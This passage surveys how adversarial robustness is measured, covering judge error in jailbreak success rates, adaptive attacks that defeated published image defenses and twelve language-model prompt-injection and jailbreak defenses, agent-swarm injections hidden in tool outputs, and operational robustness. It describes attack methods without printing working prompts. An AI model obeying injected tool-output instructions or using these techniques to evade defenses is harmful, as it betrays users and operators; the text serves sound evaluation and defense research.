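Two tests with the same goals and the same number of tries can still mislead if the judge makes mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of responses that succeed, by whatever definition the tester has in mind. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it labels as successes. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. Real successes make up a share $\alpha$ of the responses and real failures a share $1-\alpha$, so

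$$\text{expected rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, for which $\alpha$ is 0.5. The judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each system, but it makes different kinds of mistakes. On B, it catches 90 percent of the successes and mislabels 30 percent of the failures. On A, it catches 76 percent of the successes and mislabels 16 percent of the failures. The expected rates are

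$$B:\; 0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60, \qquad A:\; 0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46.$$

System B looks considerably more vulnerable, although the two systems are equally vulnerable. Using the same judge for both and checking its overall accuracy on each did not prevent this error.

In practice, judges' error rates differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study of jailbreaks in which two judges often mistook the unusual safe responses of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harmful ones. The same study gives an attack success rate of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a set of rules does the judging. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures are 64 and 36 percent, which reverses their order. Error rates can also depend on the attack. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to the request, which may lead the model to ramble, and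 common judges sometimes label rambling as success.

### Correcting a rate

If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can solve the equation for $\alpha$. With $R$ for the measured rate,

$$\alpha = \frac{R-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

For system B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system A (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in an epidemiology journal in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The tester finds the judge's error rates by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of responses.

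The correction fails if TPR and FPR are equal, a case that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rules out. Such a judge is equally likely to label a success or a failure as a success, so its verdicts carry no information about $\alpha$, and the formula divides by zero. A small difference between TPR and FPR magnifies any error in $R$, because the formula divides by that difference. An error of three percentage points in the measured rate becomes five points in the corrected rate if the difference is 0.6, and thirty if it is 0.1. TPR and FPR are also estimates from a limited number of human labels, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate to go with the formula.

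Applying error rates measured on one system to another saves a lot of labeling but is also risky. If the tester uses B's error rates to correct the rate for A, the result is (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 0.27. B's corrected rate is 0.50, so the false gap between the two systems is wider than before the correction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real data. The data are exam answers rather than attacks, but the arithmetic is the same. On a set of biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another, but the raw verdicts of a language-model judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correction with shared error rates increased the error, putting the model 33 points behind with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 49 points, entirely on the wrong side of zero. The difference between the judge's TPR and FPR was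 only 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Another method, which starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine the estimate, gave the right direction but overstated the gap. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for every system compared. If it is low, or differs a lot between systems, he advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a formula that gives a nicer result.

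### How much the judge matters in practice

Nguyen and colleagues scored their eight attacks with three judges. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. A classifier, which its developers trained on human preferences between responses, assigns a risk score. The third judge is a language model, Qwen3-30B, with instructions to check whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. Averaged over the three target models, the rates for some of the attacks were:

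| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranks first of eight under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the language model. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal, but they don't help the attacker. For the fictional scenario, the classifier counted no successes and the language model counted many, so neither judge is consistently stricter. The two may use different definitions of success, or one may be wrong, and only human labels for individual responses could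 show which.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The paper doesn't fully specify which responses each judge received when an attack produced several, so some of the disagreement may come from judges scoring different responses. The researchers ran the experiment only once, did no significance tests, and did not validate the language-model judge for this use. That judge, a Qwen3 model, also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first by its scores. The manual review supports the language model's low score for the translation attack on Vicuna, but the order of the other attacks is much less certain.

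*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on sets of 400 and 330 responses. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with the humans on 92.3 percent of the first set and 95.2 percent of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8 and 3.9 percent. Judges that give a single verdict did worse. All the data are in English, and the first set was built by the researchers who built JADES. But JADES also performed best on the second set, which came from the developers of a rival judge.

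A judge can get the overall rate nearly right while making many mistakes. By the human labels, 73 of the 330 responses in the second set were successes. Based on the scores Mu reports, the judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, counted 85, so the rates are fairly close at 22 and 26 percent. But only 55 of those 85 were real successes, and the judge missed 18 others. The two kinds of error nearly canceled here, but they might not for a different attack or model.

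*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. HarmBench's classifier, which agreed with humans on 88.3 percent of Mu's first set, agreed on only 45 percent of one model's responses to unaltered requests. Much of the difference probably comes from how the responses were selected. People labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals and left harder cases. The labelers also counted a willing response as harmful even if its content was wrong. A judge's accuracy on one set of responses is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each target system and, where it matters, for each attack.

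Adding more judges does not reliably fix this, because the same audit found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

### False positives add up over many tries

A judge that seems accurate on single responses can be badly wrong when one success in many tries counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which every response is harmless and the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of them, independently. Over 50 tries, the chance of at least one false success is $1-0.99^{50}$, or 39.5 percent. This is the repeated-attempt formula with the judge's error rate in place of $p$. With the 5.8 percent that Mu measured for the best judge, the chance would be 95 percent. It should be lower in real tests, because most failed tries are plain refusals, which are easier to judge, and because a judge's errors on similar responses are not independent.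 But to correct a success rate over many tries, a tester needs the error rates of the whole procedure, including how it selects a response.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judge errors appear to have changed a ranking of attacks. One attack generates up to 10,000 slightly altered tries per goal and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest uncorrected success rate, but it ranked last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack, which is the share of flagged responses that humans also called harmful.

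Multiplying the rate by precision is simpler than the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it corrects only for false positives. For single responses, precision equals TPR × $\alpha$ / $R$, so the product is TPR × $\alpha$, which still leaves out every real success that the judge missed. If a judge misses more successes from one attack than from another, the corrected ranking can still be wrong.

### Whether the goals are harmful

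Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate is misleading if the test's goals don't represent what the tester wants to measure. The 160 requests that Chu and colleagues used come from 16 categories, such as adult content and political activities, that AI companies restrict in their usage policies. Without any jailbreak, and with one try each, the requests had success rates of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.52 on Vicuna 7B. In some categories the rate reached 0.8 to 0.94. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that these rates are more simply explained by harmless requests than by very unsafe models. For example, one request is for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering them doesn't violate any reasonable reading of the policies.

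They examined the ten requests on political activities against the policy OpenAI probably had at the time. Answering would clearly break the policy for one request, be borderline for seven, and clearly not break it for two. Many of the requests ask whether the model *can* do something, such as produce campaign posts, without giving the details it would need. A model that replies by asking for those details has produced nothing forbidden. Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly called for a violation. Yet Chu's team had reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were most successful in this category, at over 0.80, despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

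The effect on a comparison is easy to work out. Suppose that a share $h$ of the goals are harmful, that an attack achieves a share $a$ of those, and that the model answers all the harmless ones. The measured rate is

$$h \times a + (1-h).$$

If 70 percent of the goals are harmful, a system with $a = 0.10$ scores 37 percent and a system with $a = 0.20$ scores 44 percent. The second system is twice as vulnerable as the first, but their rates look similar. A system that refuses harmless questions would also get a lower rate than one that answers them, without being any safer.

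Attack success rates are also hard to compare across categories of harm, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. If attacks succeed on 60 percent of adult content requests and 30 percent of hate speech requests, the adult content requests may have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues say the comparison would make sense if both sets came from what people ask a deployed system. The two rates would then show which kind of harm is more frequent in use, but not which kind the model resists better in an absolute sense.

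Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the requests and the judges each contribute to a model's unsafe rate. They scored the requests from five safety benchmarks, all based on the usage policies of major providers, with every benchmark's judge. They tested 13 open models and used no jailbreaks. Changing the judge typically moved a model's rate more than changing the requests did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. The difference held for 8 of the 13 models, and they call it suggestive because their sample is small. The judge's effect was clearer in the most extreme case, where one set of requests had an unsafe rate of 0.97 with its own judge, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, and 0.12 with another benchmark's judge.

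Khan and Hadfield-Menell also found that some rankings are fairly stable. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models under every combination they ranked, and two models whose safety training had been removed stayed among the four least safe. The models in the middle moved much more, and one with extra finance training ranged across nine positions. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. A large gap between two systems may therefore persist when the benchmark changes, but a small gap between two mid-ranked systems is weak evidence that one is safer.

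### Would a standard test solve this?

Using the same test settings in every paper would remove many accidental differences, but it would not guarantee a valid comparison, since systems A and B faced the same judge and still got different rates. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes a field far from such a standard, where papers differ in technical details such as how they format a conversation or compress the model, often without reporting them.

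Attack success rates can sometimes be compared even when they were measured with different procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing a system for toxic speech in Canada, where English and French are official languages. The testers need one definition of toxic speech, but different requests and perhaps different judges for each language. The definition of success, the kind of goals and the attacker's resources have to match, and each procedure has to measure its own case accurately.

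### Finding flaws without ranking systems

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that much of this criticism doesn't apply to red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, when its purpose is to find flaws. A tester who gets a model to produce one dangerous response has shown that the model can produce it, whether it took one try or 392, and whether or not the attack would work on other goals. A developer who wants to close as many gaps as possible benefits from many tries and variants, and Maple and colleagues recommend using the combined rate over all variants to set priorities.

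The finding still depends on a correct judgment that the response is harmful. Someone has to read the response, which is practical for a handful of examples but not for thousands. The exemption also ends once the developer moves from reporting flaws ("we found and fixed 40 jailbreaks") to claiming progress ("the new version is safer than the old one"), because that claim compares two versions. If the judge makes different mistakes on the new version's style of refusal, the attack success rate can fall even though the attacks work just as often.

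## How strong must the attacks in a test be?

A successful attack proves that the defended system has a weakness, but an attack success rate of zero can result from either an effective defense or a poor attack.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared attackers of different strengths against the same model. They built 100 scenarios in which a language model uses tools on a user's behalf and the output of one tool contains a hidden instruction to use an unrelated tool. Teams of AI agents wrote and revised that instruction. The model under attack was Gemini 4 Argon, without the separate defenses that normally surround it. Agents running on three weaker Gemini models succeeded in essentially none of the scenarios with 150 tries at each, so a tester who had only those attackers would have reported a nearly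 perfect defense. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 percent of scenarios with 150 tries, and in 34 percent with the full budget of 320.

A measured success rate is therefore a lower bound. Let $T$ be the attacks that the tester runs, and $A$ all the attacks that the threat model allows. Because $T$ is part of $A$,

$$\text{share of cases where some attack in } T \text{ works} \;\le\; \text{share of cases where some attack in } A \text{ works}.$$

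The left side is what the tester measures, and the right side is what the best permitted attacker could achieve. Adding an attack to $T$ can raise the left side but never lower it. For the same reason, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. This assumes that the judge counts successes correctly and that the tester keeps to the threat model. Nobody knows how large the gap between the two sides is, so a low success rate is persuasive only if the tester tried hard to raise it.

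### How a weak defense can look strong

The image attacks described earlier follow the gradient, the list of slopes that shows which way to shift each pixel. Stronger versions take many small steps and recalculate the slopes after each one. Some defenses make the slopes useless, which is called gradient masking. The attack then fails, but Carlini and colleagues point out that just as many altered images may still fool the model.

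Extreme confidence can have this effect. Suppose that a classifier computes a raw score $z$ for a label and turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

At $z = 2$ the slope is about 0.1. At $z = 20$ it is about two billionths, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can round to zero. An attack that follows $p$ then has no direction to move in, but $z$ still changes with the picture, so an attacker can follow $z$ instead.

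Something similar happened with defensive distillation, a 2016 defense whose training pushes the network's last layer to such extremes. In 2022, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated the original tests of this and other image defenses on 100 pictures each, and then repaired the attacks. These are four of their results:

| Defense | Problem with the original attack | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, repaired attack |
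|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Slopes vanished in rounding | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all network | Slopes too noisy to follow | 67% | 9% |
| JPEG compression of the input | Attack built on a model without the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Attack stopped after 10 steps | 48% | 0% |

For the noisy network, the main repair to the attack was to average over many slightly different copies of the picture. JPEG compression has no usable slopes, so the repaired attack used an approximation that does. The attack on the ensemble only needed to run for 100 steps instead of 10.

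Some defenses hold up under this kind of testing. Pintor and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained network and measured a robust accuracy of 48 percent. That figure is still an upper bound, since a stronger attack could lower it, but they found no fault in the attack that would have inflated it.

### Adaptive attacks

Carlini (2018) uses a cipher in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* to explain why testing a defense against old attacks is not enough. The cipher shifts every letter forward by 13 places, and the obvious attack shifts them back by 13. Someone could "fix" the cipher by shifting letters 14 places instead. The old attack would fail, but the cipher would be no more secure, because the attacker would only have to change one number. Similarly, a defense that stops every published attack may still fail against a slightly modified one.

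Much current practice comes from the 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues, which replaced those recommendations. They call mainly for adaptive attacks, which testers design to defeat the particular defense. Once designers finish a defense, they should try to think of every attack that might defeat it and show that each one fails. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because people tuned them against older defenses. Testers have to work out why the defense stops those attacks and change them accordingly. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against an attacker who doesn't know that the defense exists.

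The defender may still keep some secrets if they are easy to replace when leaked and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random pattern added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

An attack can be adaptive without being white-box. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) defines an adaptive attacker as one who knows a defense's prompts and decision rules but cannot access its internal parameters. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) call an attacker adaptive if they plant text, watch what the agent does, and revise the text. Two papers can therefore both report an "adaptive" success rate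 even though one attacker had a description of the defense and the other had hundreds of rounds of feedback.

Carlini's earlier recommendations include some quick checks. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and a white-box attack should do better than a black-box one. If the black-box attack does better, the defense is probably masking gradients. Carlini also warns against comparing a new defense that stops 90 percent of old attacks with an earlier one that stops 10 percent of adaptive attacks, because the new defense may be the weaker of the two. Carlini called this type of comparison the most common in the literature.

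### Testing the attack

Even after the 2019 recommendations, developers published defenses whose robustness they had overestimated, and Pintor and colleagues point to 13 of them. Deciding whether an attack is adaptive enough takes judgment, so in 2022 researchers proposed ways to test the attack itself.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a claim of robustness to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding one faulty line, without showing that the theorem is false. Critics of a defense, however, usually had to break it. The researchers' alternative is to plant a weakness that any competent attack must find:

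1. Take a test picture and make random altered copies of it, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Keep all of the defended network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups without error.
3. Count the original picture as one of the slightly altered copies. Every copy at the limit is now a permitted change that flips the network's answer.
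4. Run the attack from the defense's original evaluation against this modified network.

An attack passes the test if it finds a flip for at least 95 percent of the pictures. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of 13 published defenses. In the worst case that the paper describes in detail, the attack found a flip for only 4 percent of pictures, even though one existed for all of them. A coding error had let part of the network change its behavior during the attack. After the researchers fixed the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60 percent to 1 percent or less. The original attack on another defense ignored its detector of altered pictures. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector cut robust accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent.

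The 11 of 13 figure shows that reviewers could have spotted most of the bad evaluations without inventing a better attack. It is not an estimate for the whole field, because other researchers had already broken 11 of these defenses, which makes the sample unusually weak.

The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack was sound, but the testers had aimed it away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label. On pictures that the model already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The modified network makes no such mistakes, so the test could not expose the error. In the other, trying random changes was enough to flip the label more than 75 percent of the time, which made the test too easy. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defenses also failed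 the test, so better attacks may exist, and even their success rates are probably too low.

Pintor and colleagues look for trouble while the attack is running. Their six indicators are:

- slopes that are zero or impossible to compute;
- errors that jump around for nearly identical inputs;
- a successful picture that the attack finds and then discards;
- an attack that stops while it is still improving;
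- an attack that fools a substitute model but not the real one;
- an attack that fails even with an unlimited perturbation budget.

They found the third fault, the discarded success, in the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. They also checked six newer image defenses with a popular automated attack. Against every defense, the attack failed on some pictures even when it could change them without limit, although success is always possible in that case. This makes the defenses' reported robustness less trustworthy, though it doesn't prove that they are weak. Finding no faults wouldn't prove that a defense is strong either, because, as in software testing, it rules out only known faults.

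### Twelve language-model defenses

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers neglected these lessons when they turned to language models. Developers typically tested defenses against fixed sets of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran a generic attack with little computing power. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses, choosing and adjusting its methods for each one.

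The attacks came from four families. Gradient-based attacks adapt the methods used on images. Reinforcement learning attacks train an attacking model on its own successes and failures. Search attacks use a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. For the fourth family, human red teaming, the researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. All four repeatedly propose inputs, score the results, and keep and revise the best attempts.

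| Kind of defense | Defense | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | 95% or more |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
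| | MELON | 95% |

Developers originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. For instance, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2 percent of the time.

Attacks on the defense MELON succeeded mostly through persistent search, and knowledge of how the defense works added less. MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. On one model, an automated search for attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about MELON, and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of its design.

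As Nasr and colleagues note, the table does not rank the defenses. They followed each defense's own test procedure where they could, so the benchmarks, goals and attacks differ. PIGuard's 71 percent also came with a large loss of legitimate work, and a filter that blocks that much will block some attacks too. With PIGuard in place, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39 percent of ordinary user tasks, compared with 74 percent without it.

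In their supplementary results, the fixed AgentDojo attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, while the adaptive search succeeded 75 percent of the time. Even a defense that did nothing would have scored a perfect zero on the fixed test, so that test couldn't show whether a defense helped GPT-5 Mini. With defenses added, the adaptive search succeeded 47 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the defense, so some may have helped that model and others apparently didn't.

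People were the strongest attackers overall. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. But the human figure combines the attempts of up to several hundred people per scenario, and the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best scored 75 percent and the other two scored below the search.

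The study left out designs that fix the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted material. In most of the scenarios, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed. Nasr and colleagues note that these designs suit only some tasks. The study's results provide little evidence about how secure these designs are.

### Defenses tested since then

He and colleagues repeated the comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks on seven older defenses, using two small open models. On one model, the average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. On the other, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. These increases are far smaller than those in the earlier study. They may still overstate the real difference, because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases selected as vulnerable and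 the fixed attacks on 420.

They also built a defense, RETA, that trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, averaging 2.92 percent on one model and 3.75 percent on the other. These averages match 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials, which could be six attacks on each of 40 cases. If the tests were run that way, an attacker who could try all six attacks might have succeeded in as many as 7 of the 40 cases (17.5 percent) on the first model and 9 (22.5 percent) on the second. This is still a good result, but the developers of the defense chose the attacks.

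Another defense, Progent, works outside the model, checking every tool call against rules that the model cannot override. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks on a small open model from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. Their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. An attacker who knows the defense can still use the fixed attacks, so the best attacker must succeed at least 4.2 percent of the time on this test. The lower figure therefore suggests that the adaptive attack was weak. The researchers, who used one handwritten template, agree, and they describe the result as consistent with such defenses being harder to break, but not as proof.

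*RAISED* (2026), which presents another defense against prompt injection, interprets a failed attack more strictly. Its developers ran a published adaptive attack against their defense, but in most configurations the attack never received any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They did not report this as robustness and limited their claims to fixed attacks.

Fixed attacks can still be enough to discredit a defense. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested five defenses that screen or alter a user's prompt before a model answers it. They used 100 publicly circulating jailbreaks written in fluent language, such as role-play, none of them tailored to the defenses. Across six open models, the average success rate was 13.33 percent with no defense and between 10.66 and 16.00 percent with one, depending on the defense. A sixth defense, which monitors whole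 conversations, missed 88 percent of successful jailbreaks in a test with different attacks.

Several of these defenses were built for attacks that rely on a string of odd characters at the end of the prompt. One of them, SmoothLLM, has a mathematical guarantee, but it assumes that changing a few characters will ruin the attack, which isn't true of a fluent story. The small differences between the averages mean little. Only two of the six models were vulnerable without a defense, and the attack success rate on one model rose from 0 to 5 percent under a filter that can only block prompts, probably because of random variation or judge error. An adaptive attacker would do at least as well, since they could use the same public jailbreaks.

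### How much should the attacker be able to spend?

A stronger attack usually needs more computing power, more tries or better access, and researchers disagree about how much of each a test should allow. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has, as with modern encryption. But they do not count a defense as secure in that sense if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours. Carlini made a similar point about images in 2018, arguing that no reasonable threat model lets an attacker compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

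Others count the effort and access an attack requires as part of the risk. *RAISED* argues that repeated queries to a particular defended model give the attacker an extra capability, so a test with an adaptive attack measures something different from a test with a fixed one. The study of network intrusion detectors described earlier goes further, arguing that real intruders may not have the access that white-box attacks require. Even the 2019 recommendations allow for this to some extent, since they call for very different tests of whether outsiders can fool a particular spam filter and of how a self-driving car performs in the worst case.

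The evidence favors Nasr and colleagues on computing power and number of tries. One gradient-based attack on language models makes 256,000 queries (500 × 512) to produce a single short string, which a company might well notice. But the search attack that broke most of the AgentDojo defenses needed far fewer. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense, and few operators could rely on attackers giving up before then.

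A better argument for the other side is that real attackers may have less access than the search did. The search received detailed feedback after every try, including the filter's confidence score when it attacked a filter. Someone who plants text on a web page may never learn what a stranger's assistant did with it. But that attacker may be able to practice on their own account or on a copy of the model, then use the finished text on others. Whether limited access protects a system therefore depends on whether attackers can practice first, which a tester has to find out for each system.

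The two views lead to different tests. If the aim is to learn whether a defense can be broken, testers should know its full design, use several kinds of attack, include skilled human attackers, and continue until more effort stops producing successes. If no attack succeeds, they can report only that they failed to break the defense. If the aim is to estimate risk, they should also record how many queries, how much time and how much money each success took, and state what feedback the attacker received.

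The competition results show why the second kind of report can matter. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1 percent of participants' submissions (about one in 9) succeeded without MELON and 0.4 percent (about one in 250) succeeded with it. Both systems would fail a test that checks only whether any attack succeeded, but the difference would matter to an operator who can block an account after 20 suspicious attempts. The comparison is rough because participants varied in skill and effort. With one version of GPT-5, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON than without it.

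The cost of the cheapest attack that testers find is an upper bound on what an attacker must spend, because somebody else may find a cheaper one. A measured success rate is likewise only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve. A measured cost can also go out of date quickly. In experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, attackers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against that same model in 27 percent of scenarios within 150 tries. When the researchers switched the attackers to Gemini 4 Argon and left the defender unchanged, the attackers succeeded in 66 percent of scenarios within the same number of tries.

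## What is operational robustness, and how does it differ from laboratory robustness?

Recording the resources each successful attack requires makes a test more realistic, but most testers still attack a model on its own, with inputs they control. Laboratory robustness is resistance to attack in such a test. Operational robustness is how well a defended system keeps doing its job when attacked under the conditions of actual use, including the access and resources attackers would have.

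That is a working definition, since researchers and officials have not agreed on one. US defense guidance mostly defines operational *testing*, not operational robustness. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals from the US military's advanced research agency, defines operational testing as testing a system in an environment that closely matches the one it will face when deployed, with a red team acting as the adversary. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires operational cybersecurity tests to include representative users and a representative environment. That environment can include maintainers, network defenders, the help desk, training, and other systems that exchange information with the one being tested.

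That rule concerns cybersecurity in general. For AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) provides procedures for operational testing, and the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development.

Civilian guidance is similar. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a definition of a red team that, as paraphrased in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), includes showing what works for the defenders in an operational environment. NIST also says that security evaluations must keep changing because real attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets and defenses.

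These definitions cover who and what a test should include, but not what counts as the system doing its job. A delivery vehicle's job might be to arrive on time, while the job of the assistant that sorts security alerts is to sort serious incidents correctly. A tester has to choose a measure of success before an operational result can be interpreted.

### What changes outside the laboratory

| | Typical laboratory test | Actual use |
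|---|---|---|
| Access | The tester has the model and feeds inputs straight into it | The attacker must gain whatever access the attack needs |
| Control of the input | The tester sets every pixel | The attacker changes an object, and a sensor records it |
| Conditions | One fixed file | Distance, angle, light and weather vary |
| System | The model alone | Sensors, data stores, other software and people |
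| Time and cost | Usually left out of the score | Limits on what the attacker can do |

A success rate may not fully reflect the effect of an attacker's access. In the RAND experiment described earlier, an attacker with full knowledge of a small image classifier cut its accuracy to 8 percent, and an outsider cut it to 18 percent. Zhang and colleagues then made the outsider's task harder by blurring the pictures used to train the substitute model, as if the two sides had different cameras. Accuracy under attack rose only to 20 percent. But the outsider had to collect, label and clean a whole set of training data. In this experiment, poor access mainly added to the attacker's work, which a success rate doesn't measure.

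The defender's options also change in actual use. An operator who learns that somebody has stolen the model's parameters can replace the model. Zhang and colleagues considered an operator who splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and keeps the spares in reserve. The thief's white-box attack then becomes a weaker black-box attack on the replacement. But each model learns from less data and is easier to attack, so they judge that the method generally does more harm than good unless the operator has unlimited data.

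Operational robustness depends partly on how quickly each side can respond to the other. Zhang and colleagues compare AI systems to radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and had to replace its own quickly. They estimate that developing a fix for an attacked AI system takes days to weeks, and that installing a software update takes hours. The time needed to notice the attack is much less predictable, because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. Attacks on two systems with the same attack success rate could therefore cause very different amounts of harm if one operator notices after a day and the other after a year.

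### Weighting failures by how often they occur

A camera system that fails in fog is a bigger problem in a harbor than in a desert. Reliability engineers account for this with an operational profile, the probability distribution of a system's inputs or conditions during use.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational*, apply the idea to neural networks. They divide the possible inputs into $m$ small cells. For each cell $i$, they estimate the failure rate $\lambda_i$ and the probability $Op_i$ that the next input will fall in that cell. The chance that the classifier gets the next input wrong is then

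$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i.$$

Each cell must be small enough that all its inputs have the same correct label, because the method compares the model's answers with that label. Checking only that the answers stay the same would not be enough, because a useless classifier that calls everything a dog would count as perfectly robust.

As an invented example with three much coarser cells, suppose a car's camera reads road signs:

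| Condition | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Rain | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Night | 5% | 60% | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.3% |

A plain average of the three failure rates is 23.7 percent, far too high an estimate for this car. If the same camera goes into a delivery van that meets 20 percent of its signs in daylight, 20 percent in rain and 60 percent at night, its failure rate is 0.2 + 2 + 36 = 38.2 percent, although the model has not changed.

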